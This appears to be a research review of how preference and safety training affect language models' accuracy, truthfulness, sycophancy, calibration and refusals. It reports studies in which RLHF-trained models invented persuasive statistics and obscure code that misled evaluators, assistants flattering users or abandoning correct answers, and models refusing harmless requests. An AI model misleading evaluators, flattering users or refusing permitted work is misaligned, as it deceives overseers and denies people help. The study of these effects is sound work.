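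None of these open models learned mainly from human ratings, so their scores are limited evidence about RLHF in the original sense. According to Ettinger and colleagues, an AI judge labeled the preference pairs for Tülu 3. For Olmo 3 Think, they used no judge and always took the preferred answer from Qwen 3 32B, a strong model, and the rejected one from Qwen 3 0.6B, a very weak one. Those two models average 83% and 35% on ten of the tests, so the preferred answer was usually the more accurate one, and the covariance between correctness and reward was probably strongly positive. The results are good evidence that preference training need not lower accuracy, but much weaker evidence about what happens when hurried or poorly informed people do the rating.

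### Does the choice of algorithm matter?

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO, starting from the same supervised model, built on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, and using the same mixture of ordinary and safety-related data. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) learns from single answers marked good or bad. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) combines imitation of good answers with a preference term and needs no reference model.

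A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, judged whether each answer was at least as accurate and complete as a reference answer. On prompts similar to the training data, the methods did about equally well. The last two columns below show how many percentage points each method lost on AlpacaEval, whose prompts were less like the training data. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. The safety columns show the share of harmful requests that the model answered at temperature 1, in two sets of prompts that were not in the training data.

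| Method | Harmful requests answered, BeaverTails | Harmful requests answered, DataAdvisor | Factual loss, temperature 0.1 | Factual loss, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model only | 58.1% | 91.3% | 14.1 | 13.5 |
| DPO | 11.0% | 2.4% | 14.6 | 10.3 |
| PPO | 17.9% | 2.0% | 17.3 | 18.8 |
| KTO | 28.6% | 34.3% | 12.5 | 12.8 |
| ORPO | 41.6% | 45.8% | 16.0 | 15.5 |

DPO and PPO were clearly the safest. All four methods wrongly refused at most about 5% of harmless requests, so DPO and PPO did not become safe by refusing everything. Janiak and colleagues conclude that DPO and KTO best preserve factual accuracy, but at low temperature DPO lost slightly more accuracy than the supervised model did.

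I trust the safety ranking more than the factual one, because the judge agreed with human annotators 98.4% of the time on safety but only 77.6% on factual accuracy. DPO and KTO also tended to write longer answers, which may have raised their scores on a measure that counts completeness. The supervised model had seen no safety data, so the gap between it and the other four reflects new data as well as a new training method.

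### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Leaving worked examples out of the prompt puts a base model at a disadvantage and exaggerates the benefit of later training. Raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt. RLHF raised the benchmark scores of Bai and colleagues' large models only when the prompt had no worked examples, which suggests that it had partly taught them what the examples would have shown.

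The prompt can change which training stage appears to lower the score. On DROP without worked examples, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 27.5 before fine-tuning, 15.8 after supervised fine-tuning and 13.1 after RLHF, so supervised fine-tuning seems to have caused most of the decline. With worked examples, the supervised model scored slightly above the original GPT-3, and the score fell only after RLHF.

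The format of an answer can also lower its score, even when the answer is correct. One DROP question asks which age group had the second most people, and the reference answer is "25 to 44". A model that replies "People aged 25 to 44 came second" is right, but only three of its seven words match, so its F1 score is 0.6 instead of 1. Ouyang and colleagues also cut off every answer at the first line break. These format effects may explain part of InstructGPT's loss. Relative to the supervised model, RLHF lowered all four scores in the table that depend on matching a reference text and slightly raised all three that depend on choosing an option. This pattern can't be a general rule, though, because the scores for news summaries, which also depend on overlap, held steady.

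The problem persists in newer evaluations. Lambert and colleagues attribute many of the lowest scores in their comparisons to models breaking the required format or repeating themselves. That is probably why Qwen 2.5 72B scored 34.2 on DROP while the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B scored 54.4.

Later training stages usually bring new data as well as a new objective. Tülu 3's pool of preference prompts included 65,530 that combined older requests with the kinds of constraint that IFEval tests. Supervised fine-tuning had used none of these prompts. The smallest model's IFEval score rose by 8 points after preference training, but practice on similar tasks may have contributed as much to that gain as the preference comparisons.

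A before-and-after comparison can also cover several kinds of training at once. *How2Everything* (2026) reports that OLMo 2 1B scored 6.39 on a test of writing step-by-step instructions before post-training and 5.96 afterwards. Post-training for that model family included supervised fine-tuning, preference training with DPO, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) credits the verifiable-reward stage with notable improvements in the larger models. The small drop therefore can't be attributed to preference training. The answers also became about a fifth shorter, which may have affected the score.

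Published scores also depend on which version developers choose to release. Ettinger and colleagues tried several learning rates and dataset sizes for DPO and picked the best candidates partly by their scores on the same suite of tests. This selection somewhat inflates the reported gains, and a team that tuned less carefully might see losses.

Small changes in scores may be noise. Ettinger and colleagues ran their tests repeatedly and found a typical standard deviation of about 1.5 points on GPQA but only 0.25 on MATH. The difference between two single GPQA runs has a standard deviation of about 2 points, so the 32-billion-parameter model's gain of 1.9 points after DPO could easily be chance. The 7-billion-parameter model's loss of 2 points on MATH is far too large to be test noise. These figures cover only repeated testing, and repeating the training might add more variation.

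### Designs that isolate preference training

At a minimum, a comparison should use two models that differ only by the preference stage and test them with the same prompts and marking rules. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) does this for OLMo 2, Tülu 3 and several other families, although its two SmolLM2 models differ by both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Bai and colleagues replaced the ordinary supervised stage with a step that trained the model to behave as if it had a helpful prompt, so their before-and-after difference comes mostly from RLHF.

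Neither design separates the effect of the preference objective from that of the new data. Ettinger and colleagues separated them using an early 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 Think that averaged 70.3 on ten tests. When they trained it further to imitate the preferred answers, the average fell to 64.5. When they used DPO to make it favour those answers over the weak model's, the average rose to 72.9. The gain therefore came from the contrast between good and bad answers, not from the good answers alone. IFEval fell in both cases, from 79.7 to 76.0 with imitation and to 75.2 with DPO, so the preferred answers are a likelier cause of that loss than the preference objective.

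Another experiment tested DPO with and without later reinforcement learning. DPO raised the average score from 70.1 to 72.7 without it and from 71.9 to 74.1 with it. The gain from DPO was therefore still more than 2 points after reinforcement learning, though each figure comes from a single run.

The DPO model also solved more AIME problems than the supervised model when both had up to 32 attempts per problem. Ettinger and colleagues take this as a sign that preference training extended what the model could do, rather than just making its usual answers more consistent. But the same result could occur if training made correct solutions more likely when the model could already produce them. If training raises the chance of a correct solution from 1% to 5% per attempt, the chance of at least one in 32 attempts rises from about 28% to 81%.

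## Does preference training make answers less truthful or confidence less reliable?

Preference training can make answers less truthful and confidence less reliable, and average benchmark scores would hardly show either effect. Raters who can't check an answer may reward it for sounding convincing or agreeing with the user, so a model can win more approval without being right more often. Its confidence can also match its accuracy less closely while its exam results stay the same. In experiments, better rewards have reduced both problems.

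### Convincing mistakes

Suppose raters approve or reject each answer without knowing the truth. Let p be the share of answers that are correct, a the share of correct answers that raters approve, and f the share of wrong answers that they approve. Then

approval = p·a + (1 − p)·f

A model can raise its approval by being right more often or by making its mistakes more convincing. Suppose half of its answers are correct, and raters approve 70% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones, for an overall approval rate of 55%. Raising accuracy by 10 points lifts overall approval to 58%, while raising approval of incorrect answers to 60% lifts it to 65%. More convincing mistakes also weaken the incentive to be accurate, because each extra point of accuracy then adds only 0.1 points of approval instead of 0.3.

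Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens with real evaluators. For reading comprehension, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and to argue for its choice. They ran RLHF twice, once with a reward model fitted to human judgements of such arguments and once with one fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For programming, they trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model and imitated a hurried human judge by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests for its task.

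People then judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. The 35 reading evaluators, hired through the freelance site Upwork, had three minutes per question. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

| Experiment | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
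|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, but after training with the task-specific reward, evaluators judged it less accurately than chance. The trained reading model invented statistics that evaluators found persuasive. It also stopped arguing for one option and then the other, an inconsistency that had revealed many of the original model's mistakes. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so evaluators had to rely on their own small tests. One of its programs passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones, while the original model's program for the same task passed 58.3% of the official tests.

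In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded models for actual correctness, checked against the known answers and the full set of tests. Correctness rose, and the models' mistakes misled evaluators far less often. The problem was therefore mainly the reward, not reinforcement learning. The models were small, the time limits were tight, and the programming result rests on only ten evaluators and a simulated judge, so the size of the effect in commercial models could be quite different.

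### Agreement with the user

Raters may also approve of an answer because it matches what the user already believes. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found signs of this in Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants also gave more positive feedback on poems, arguments and mathematical solutions that the user claimed to like. When a user attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error, even though each could name the right poet when asked.

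To see whether human preferences encourage this, the researchers had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. They used the labels to predict which answer people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but raters also rewarded truthfulness, and no single feature changed an answer's probability of being preferred by more than about 6%. This looks like a modest bias in the ratings that strong optimisation could amplify.

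Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 misconceptions and examined the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. It scored a persuasive endorsement of the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the endorsement, but it scored lower 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. These figures are close to a worst case, because the researchers selected each endorsement as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

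Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. Picking the best of up to 32 answers made a model less likely to accept a wrong suggestion or repeat a wrong attribution. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 gave biased feedback and repeated wrong attributions more often, but it was already sycophantic when that stage began.

Later measurements also trace part of the problem to earlier stages. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models with mostly 7 or 8 billion parameters, from base models to released ones. On multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly, they measured its "gap", the logarithm of how many times more probable it made its own answer than a particular wrong one. They then added a claim that the wrong answer was right and measured how far the gap shrank:

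push = gap before the claim − gap after it

The model switches to the wrong answer only if the claim shifts its preference by at least as much as it originally favored the right answer. A more confident model therefore switches less often, even if the claim influences it just as much, so a low rate of changed answers doesn't prove that a model resists influence.

Every base model was already influenced by claims in the prompt, and more by a professor's than by an unreliable stranger's. Post-training changed the size of these effects but rarely their order. When the user objected in conversation without giving a reason or an alternative, the base models abandoned at most 20% of their correct answers at nearly every level of confidence. But most released models abandoned more than half of the answers they were least confident in, and between 6 and 52% of the fifth they were most confident in.

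The tendency had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning, so preference training was not its only cause. DPO then reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2. Yao and colleagues measured only the probabilities of the answer letters, without having the models reason first, so their results may not hold for current reasoning models.

Sycophancy is also hard to define. Giving way to an objection can be reasonable, since the user may know better. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identified five ways researchers measure sycophancy and found that none of this research tested whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

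Users noticed sycophancy in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days because it was excessively flattering and agreeable. That May, OpenAI said the problem was partly due to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the main reward that limited sycophancy. Automated evaluations and a trial with some users had produced good results. Several expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test specifically for sycophancy and went ahead. Because OpenAI had made several changes at once, it is unclear from this episode how much the ratings contributed.

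### Truthfulness and four other aspects of trust

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, measured wider effects of training on ordinary preference data. They trained three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters and the original Llama 7B on about 100,000 comparisons from Anthropic's work on helpful and harmless assistants. They fine-tuned each model to imitate the preferred answers, then applied either PPO or DPO.

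| Aspect | What the test measured | Average change | Stage mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA | 25% lower | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Stereotypes | Agreement with biased statements | 150% higher | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Ethics | Failure to recognise wrong actions | 31% lower | All stages contributed |
| Privacy | Disclosure of personal information that the user had asked the model to protect | 12% higher | PPO or DPO |
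| Toxicity | The most toxic of five continuations | Negligible | None |

Two of these changes may have the same cause, a greater tendency to say "yes". The stereotype test counted how often a model said "yes" to a biased statement, and the ethics test counted how often it said "no" when asked whether an immoral action was wrong. Saying "yes" more often would therefore make a model look both more biased and more ethical. The researchers suggest that sycophancy explains the increase in bias.

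The truthfulness result conflicts with several others. InstructGPT gave more truthful answers after RLHF, and Tülu 3's TruthfulQA scores rose after DPO. Janiak and colleagues started from the same Llama 7B but used other data. With more random word sampling, their DPO and KTO models lost less factual accuracy on unfamiliar prompts than their supervised model did. The most likely explanation for the conflict is the training data. A preferred answer need only be better than its rival, so a model that copies it can learn bad habits. In Anthropic's data, for example, the preferred reply to a question about whether blonde people are dumb began by claiming that some stereotypes are well founded. Most of the lost truthfulness came from training the model to imitate such answers, before PPO or DPO was applied.

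### Measuring calibration

Researchers usually measure calibration by sorting answers into bins of similar confidence and comparing each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N)·|accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a model answers 100 questions as follows.

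| Average confidence | Answers | Correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 (80%) | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 75% | 30 | 21 (70%) | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 55% | 20 | 12 (60%) | 0.05 | 0.010 |

The ECE is 0.10, so the model's confidence is off by 10 percentage points on average. But a low ECE does not guarantee useful confidence. This model answers 73% of the questions correctly, so if it assigned 73% confidence to every answer, its ECE would be zero. A user still couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) therefore also measures how well confidence separates the two.

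OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which contains the best-known example of worse calibration after RLHF, also reports almost no change in average accuracy. On the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, the base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI left out written answers because the RLHF model's ability to follow instructions would probably have given it an advantage. Scores on some individual exams changed more. They rose from 51.7% to 63.3% on a chemistry olympiad exam and from 57.5% to 67.5% on the quantitative part of the GRE, a graduate school admissions test, but fell from 90.9% to 84.1% on the SAT writing test and from 91.4% to 86.2% on SAT mathematics.

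GPT-4 was clearly less well calibrated after post-training, with its expected calibration error on a subset of MMLU rising from 0.007 to 0.074. Its confidence could still be informative. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that, on questions for the US medical licensing exam, answers to which GPT-4 assigned an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5's answers at a similar probability were right 55% of the time.

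The open models that Yao and colleagues studied show much the same pattern as GPT-4. Post-training multiplied the chosen answer's lead over the runner-up by about 2 to 20, but changed MMLU accuracy by only a few points. The released models typically gave their chosen answer a probability between 0.89 and 1, well above their accuracy. In Tülu 3, the lead grew during both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, then stayed level during training with verifiable rewards.

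Pretraining tends to produce calibrated probabilities. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains that if a model consistently gave its likelier outputs too much probability, scaling those probabilities down would improve its prediction of text. Pretraining trains the model to predict text better, so it tends to remove this error.

Reinforcement learning instead tends to shift probability towards the most likely answer, as in the earlier two-answer example. This happens even if the reward is perfectly accurate, because a model that gives option A a 60% chance of being right gets the most reward by choosing A every time. The model may still be able to express its uncertainty in words. *Just Ask for Calibration* found that GPT-4's stated probabilities were substantially better calibrated than the probabilities it assigned to its answers.

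### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew it. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. Some errors of this kind are expected after pretraining, because no pattern connects a person with their birthday. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues' theory predicts that a base model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

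A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but most tests discourage that. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined grade this way, and the tenth gives only partial credit for expressing uncertainty. A developer who trains and selects models for high scores on these tests will tend to get models that guess instead of answering "I don't know".

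Their proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right then expects to score

p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t)

by answering, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9, a mistake costs 9 points, so a model that is 80% sure should abstain. The rule can also change which model looks better. In the earlier example, ordinary grading favours model B, which answers every question, over the more cautious model A by 70 to 54. At t = 0.5, where a mistake costs one point, A's 6 mistakes and B's 30 put A ahead by 48 to 40.

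The argument about incentives is sound, but Kalai and colleagues did not measure how much guessing such grading has caused. The argument also applies more directly to verifiable rewards, which are normally given only for a correct final answer, than to human preferences. A rater can prefer an honest "I don't know" to a bluff if they recognise the bluff. Kalai and colleagues note that RLHF and DPO have reduced some falsehoods, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

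### Rewarding honest confidence

A reward can cover confidence as well as correctness. Suppose a model states confidence q, and c is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model loses (c − q)² points and its true chance of being right is p, its expected loss is

p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

For a given answer, the model can change only the last part, which is smallest when q equals p, so its best strategy is to report its true confidence.

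*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tests related changes to RLHF. One of them, PPO-C, adjusts the reward so that stating high confidence increases it only when the answer scores better than recent answers did. The results below are for Llama 3 8B answering without a reasoning trace.

| Training | CommonsenseQA: ECE | CommonsenseQA: accuracy | SciQ: ECE | SciQ: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
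| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.208 | 71.8% | 0.093 | 87.3% |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.173 | 76.4% | 0.068 | 91.1% |
| PPO-C | 0.046 | 77.0% | 0.032 | 90.6% |

PPO-C cut the calibration error by about three-quarters on CommonsenseQA and by half on SciQ, a set of science questions, with almost no change in accuracy. Ordinary PPO made calibration slightly worse in Mistral 7B but improved it here, so RLHF doesn't always increase overconfidence. PPO-C helped little on school mathematics problems that Llama had to answer without writing out any working. Llama got only about 10% of them right, and its calibration error was still 0.80 after PPO-C.

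Longer answers need to express doubt in their wording. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) describes a Llama 2 7B model trained to do this with reinforcement learning. On biographies, its calibration error was lower than the 0.282 of GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt. Asking GPT-4 to express its uncertainty reduced GPT-4's error to 0.210 and raised its accuracy from 71.8% to 76.0%, so prompting alone achieved part of the gain. Merging a trained model's weights with those of an earlier version can also recover some calibration.

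### Losses from the reward and losses from the method

Sycophancy and persuasive mistakes depend mainly on what developers reward. Wen and colleagues' control experiment supports this for persuasion, and Sharma and colleagues ran a similar comparison for sycophancy. Sharma's team told a model to agree with users' misconceptions, generated 4,096 answers for each misconception and kept the answer that a judge scored highest. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen answers were sycophantic when Claude 2's reward model was the judge. The figure was about 25% with an ideal judge that always scored truthful answers highest, presumably because the model had produced no truthful answers to the remaining prompts. A better judge would remove most of the sycophancy, but collecting more ratings from non-experts may not produce a better judge, because the crowd-workers in the same study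 also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

Poorer calibration of a model's answer probabilities is the closest thing to an inherent drawback of preference training, because any reward for giving the best answer encourages the model to give it every time. Training with verifiable rewards creates the same incentive, so the problem is not specific to human preferences. It matters most to people who use those probabilities, or the variation between repeated answers, to detect uncertainty.

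## What does training a model to withhold dangerous outputs cost?

How much accuracy a model loses depends mostly on how developers train it to withhold dangerous outputs. In one experiment, training on 1,000 short refusals cut a reasoning model's accuracy almost in half, while a gentler method made another model safer but left it solving one fewer mathematics problem in every 200. On dangerous subjects, much of an apparent loss can come from the model refusing questions rather than lacking knowledge. Developers can also block dangerous answers with filters outside the model, which leave its abilities intact but stop some harmless requests.

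### The Safety Tax experiment

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when developers add safety training to a finished reasoning model. The main model tested was s1.1-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters that other researchers had made by fine-tuning a Qwen chat model on reasoning traces. Huang's team trained it further on 1,000 harmful requests, in five passes, and compared two kinds of response. In the DirectRefusal dataset, every trace was the sentence "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. The SafeChain dataset had long traces about why someone might ask and what harm could result, also followed by a refusal.

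The researchers measured accuracy on two mathematics tests (AIME 2024 and MATH500) and the science questions in GPQA. To measure harmfulness, they sent the model 1,000 unseen requests from BeaverTails and had an automatic classifier count the harmful answers.

| Version | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
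| Reasoning model | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After short refusals | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After refusals with reasoning | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on short refusals lowered average accuracy from 63.40% to 32.49%, which confirms the reported drop of about 31 points. The model lost 49% of its original score and ended up less accurate than the ordinary model it came from. Training on refusals with reasoning lowered accuracy by only 7.09 points, but that model still gave harmful answers to nearly a third of the requests.

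Huang and colleagues repeated the GPQA test with two other reasoning models made from the same Qwen model. Training on short refusals lowered accuracy by 15.2 points in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and 14.6 points in LIMO-32B, compared with 23.2 in s1.1-32B. Training on refusals with reasoning lowered it by 1.0 points in the DeepSeek model and 8.1 in LIMO, but did little for safety. Harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1% in the DeepSeek model and rose from 29.5% to 30.5% in LIMO. LIMO therefore lost accuracy without becoming safer, so the results don't show a consistent trade-off between accuracy and safety.

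The training data likely explains the large losses. It contained only harmful requests, and every trace in DirectRefusal was the same short sentence, so the model may have learned to stop thinking early on ordinary problems too. But short traces can't be the whole explanation. Xie, Huang and colleagues, including one of the *Safety Tax* researchers, ran similar training on the smaller s1.1-7B in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). Average accuracy on four tests fell from 57.8% to 18.5% after training on short refusals, and to 40.7% and 21.1% after training on two datasets that included safety reasoning.

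Xie and colleagues suspect that the damage comes from making a model imitate text unlike its own, since other models or people had written the safety data. Accuracy recovered by 30 points in the short-refusal case when s1.1-7B first rephrased the data in its own words, which supports this explanation. The exact scores warrant some caution because the researchers allowed only 5,000 tokens for the trace and answer together, and because even before safety training the model scored half as well as a Qwen chat model of the same size on one test, MMLU-Pro.

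Both teams used supervised fine-tuning, so neither measured RLHF. In Huang's setup, nothing rewarded good answers to ordinary questions or penalised drifting from the original model. In RLHF, developers usually mix harmful requests with ordinary ones, and a penalty limits the drift. Huang and colleagues note that DeepSeek used reinforcement learning at this stage of R1's training to improve helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together. They say their findings may or may not carry over to such methods.

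The experiments are good evidence that a crude method can ruin a reasoning model, but weak evidence that safety training must do so. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* calls the loss inevitable and cites Huang's study among its evidence. *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a reinforcement learning method meant to avoid the loss, has a better definition. It defines the safety tax as only a measured drop in reasoning performance relative to the same model before safety training, so the tax can be zero.

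### Reasoning training can weaken safety

Huang's results also show that the Qwen model became less safe after it was trained to reason. The ordinary model gave harmful answers to 16.7% of requests, while the three reasoning models made from it did so 29.5 to 60.4% of the time. The more accurate the reasoning model, the more often it gave harmful answers, though three models are too few to establish a rule.

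Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, found a smaller effect when they switched the reasoning trace on and off in the same model, Qwen3. They measured the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe final answer.

| Qwen3 size | Without a trace | With a trace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 40.8% |
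| 4 billion | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8 billion | 18.3% | 20.0% |

The increase in the largest model could be due to chance. When the researchers also counted unsafe material in the trace, the increases were larger, between 5 and 13 points. Since the parameters were identical, this comparison measures the effect of writing a trace, not of training a model to reason.

Their results for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 models come closer to testing the effect of training. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time, the finished Instruct model 3.9% and the finished Think model 7.6%. Think was less safe than Instruct, but their training data differed in other ways. DPO made both models less safe in these tests, whereas the OLMo team's own safety score for Think rose slightly at that stage.

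*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compares 32 models under attack, and the three safest were all reasoning models (GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking). Training a model to reason about safety rules, as in deliberative alignment, can make the reasoning trace part of the protection. Training for problem-solving alone seems to weaken safety, because it gives a model plenty of practice at completing tasks and none at declining them. Latif and colleagues consider such a tension between problem-solving and safety plausible but did not show that it caused their results.

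They did test how much restoring safety afterwards reduces accuracy. They used VibeThinker-3B, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-3B. It gave unsafe responses to 15.4% of harmful requests, compared with 10.5% for the Qwen model. The method, ESPG, makes 30 slightly altered copies of the model at each step and scores their responses. It then shifts the model's parameters towards the alterations that scored best, while also pulling the parameters back towards their original values. The researchers rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and for helping with harmless ones, using only 15 of each for training. They put a safety instruction in the prompt during training and removed it for testing.

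| Version of VibeThinker-3B | Unsafe responses | Mathematics problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.4% | 186 |
| ESPG | 9.9% | 185 |
| ESPG without the pull towards the original | 13.8% | 183 |
| GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm | 15.2% | 176 |

ESPG brought the model back to roughly the safety level of its Qwen predecessor, and the model solved one fewer problem in 200, which could easily be noise. GRPO did worse on both safety and problem solving, but it used different data and a different amount of sampling, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two algorithms.

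I think the result is promising, but it doesn't prove that restoring safety has no downsides. Latif and colleagues trained each version once, used the same Claude model as judge in training and testing, and had already checked some exploratory runs on the test prompts. They measured accuracy only in mathematics. They also had no suitable test of over-refusal, so the model may have become safer partly by refusing harmless requests more often.

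### Lost ability and withheld answers

Suppose a model would answer 80% of a biology test correctly, but after safety training it refuses 10% of the questions because they look dangerous. If it would have been right on 80% of those, its score falls by 0.10 × 80, or 8 points, to 72%. It has lost no knowledge at all. More generally,

fall in score = s·a + (1 − s)·d

where s is the share of questions refused, a is the accuracy the model would have had on them, and d is the fall in its accuracy on the questions it still answers. Only d measures lost ability. An 8-point fall with no refusals would be a real loss of 8 points.

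Dividing correct answers by answered questions does not fully solve the problem, because the refused questions may be unusually easy or hard. Suppose a model that scores 80% on a test is trained to refuse 10% of the questions, and it would have got 95% of those right. Its accuracy on the questions it still answers would be about 78%, which looks like a slight loss of ability even though its ability hasn't changed. Researchers need to compare both versions of the model on the same questions.

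One question in *Safety Tax* illustrates both kinds of loss. When the researchers asked for the Spanish equivalent of the "f-word", the original reasoning model found one after reasoning at length. The model trained on short refusals declined to answer, and the one trained on refusals with reasoning wrongly concluded that no direct equivalent existed.

The researchers did not report how many test answers were refusals. MATH500 contains no dangerous problems, so sensible caution can't explain the 43-point fall in the model's score. The model might have refused some problems by mistake, or stopped reasoning too soon on problems it could still solve. Either would make it less useful, but would not mean training had erased its knowledge of mathematics.

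### How often do models refuse harmless requests?

Current models rarely refuse the prompts in older over-refusal tests, such as questions about how to kill a computer process, but they still refuse some harmless prompts in harder tests. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran six commercial models on 5,914 prompts from sets of harmless requests and counted the models' own refusals separately from blocks by the provider's filters. On OR-Bench-Hard, refusals and filter blocks together left nearly a quarter of the prompts unanswered for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Refusals were also somewhat random. When Jordan repeated refused prompts that were not clearly harmful, each model answered some of them on one attempt and refused them on another.

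Over-refusal is much worse in some specialist fields. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 protein-design tasks, each written in three versions that differ mainly in the target. One task asks for a protein that binds to a common human receptor in one version, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in another, and a bacterial toxin on the US government's list of dangerous agents in the third. In May 2026, the researchers ran all 141 prompts five times on each of 19 models. Refusal rates ranged from almost zero to about 95%, and three models refused more than half of the benign prompts.

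A low refusal rate isn't necessarily good, since some models also answered requests they should have refused. Weidener and colleagues therefore used Youden's J, which is essentially the refusal rate on risky prompts minus the refusal rate on benign ones. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores zero. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at refusing risky prompts.

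These rates do not measure how training changed the models' parameters. Nearly all of the refusals from Anthropic's models had the same reason code, and Weidener and colleagues think the company's access system explains them better than the models themselves do. A researcher whose request is refused gets no answer in either case, but only training a model to refuse could also damage its other abilities.

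### Comparison with a helpful-only model

To isolate the effect of safety training, researchers need to compare the model with a "helpful-only" version, trained without the part that teaches it to refuse. If the safer version scored lower on harmless subjects, that would show lost ability, and the gap on dangerous subjects would show how much it withholds.

Developers mainly use helpful-only versions to find out how dangerous a model could be. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that refusals can make a model look less capable than it is on tests related to biological weapons. Anthropic therefore gave experts an earlier helpful-only snapshot for most of this testing and took several automated test scores from it. Even that version refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the tasks.

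Such scores don't measure the safety tax, because an earlier snapshot differs from the final model in more than its safety training. They also cover the subjects where refusals matter most. The expert testers found that the model presented overoptimistic plans and gave figures that turned out to be guesses. Anthropic noted that these faults may be worse in the helpful-only version. If so, removing safety training does not improve a model in every respect.

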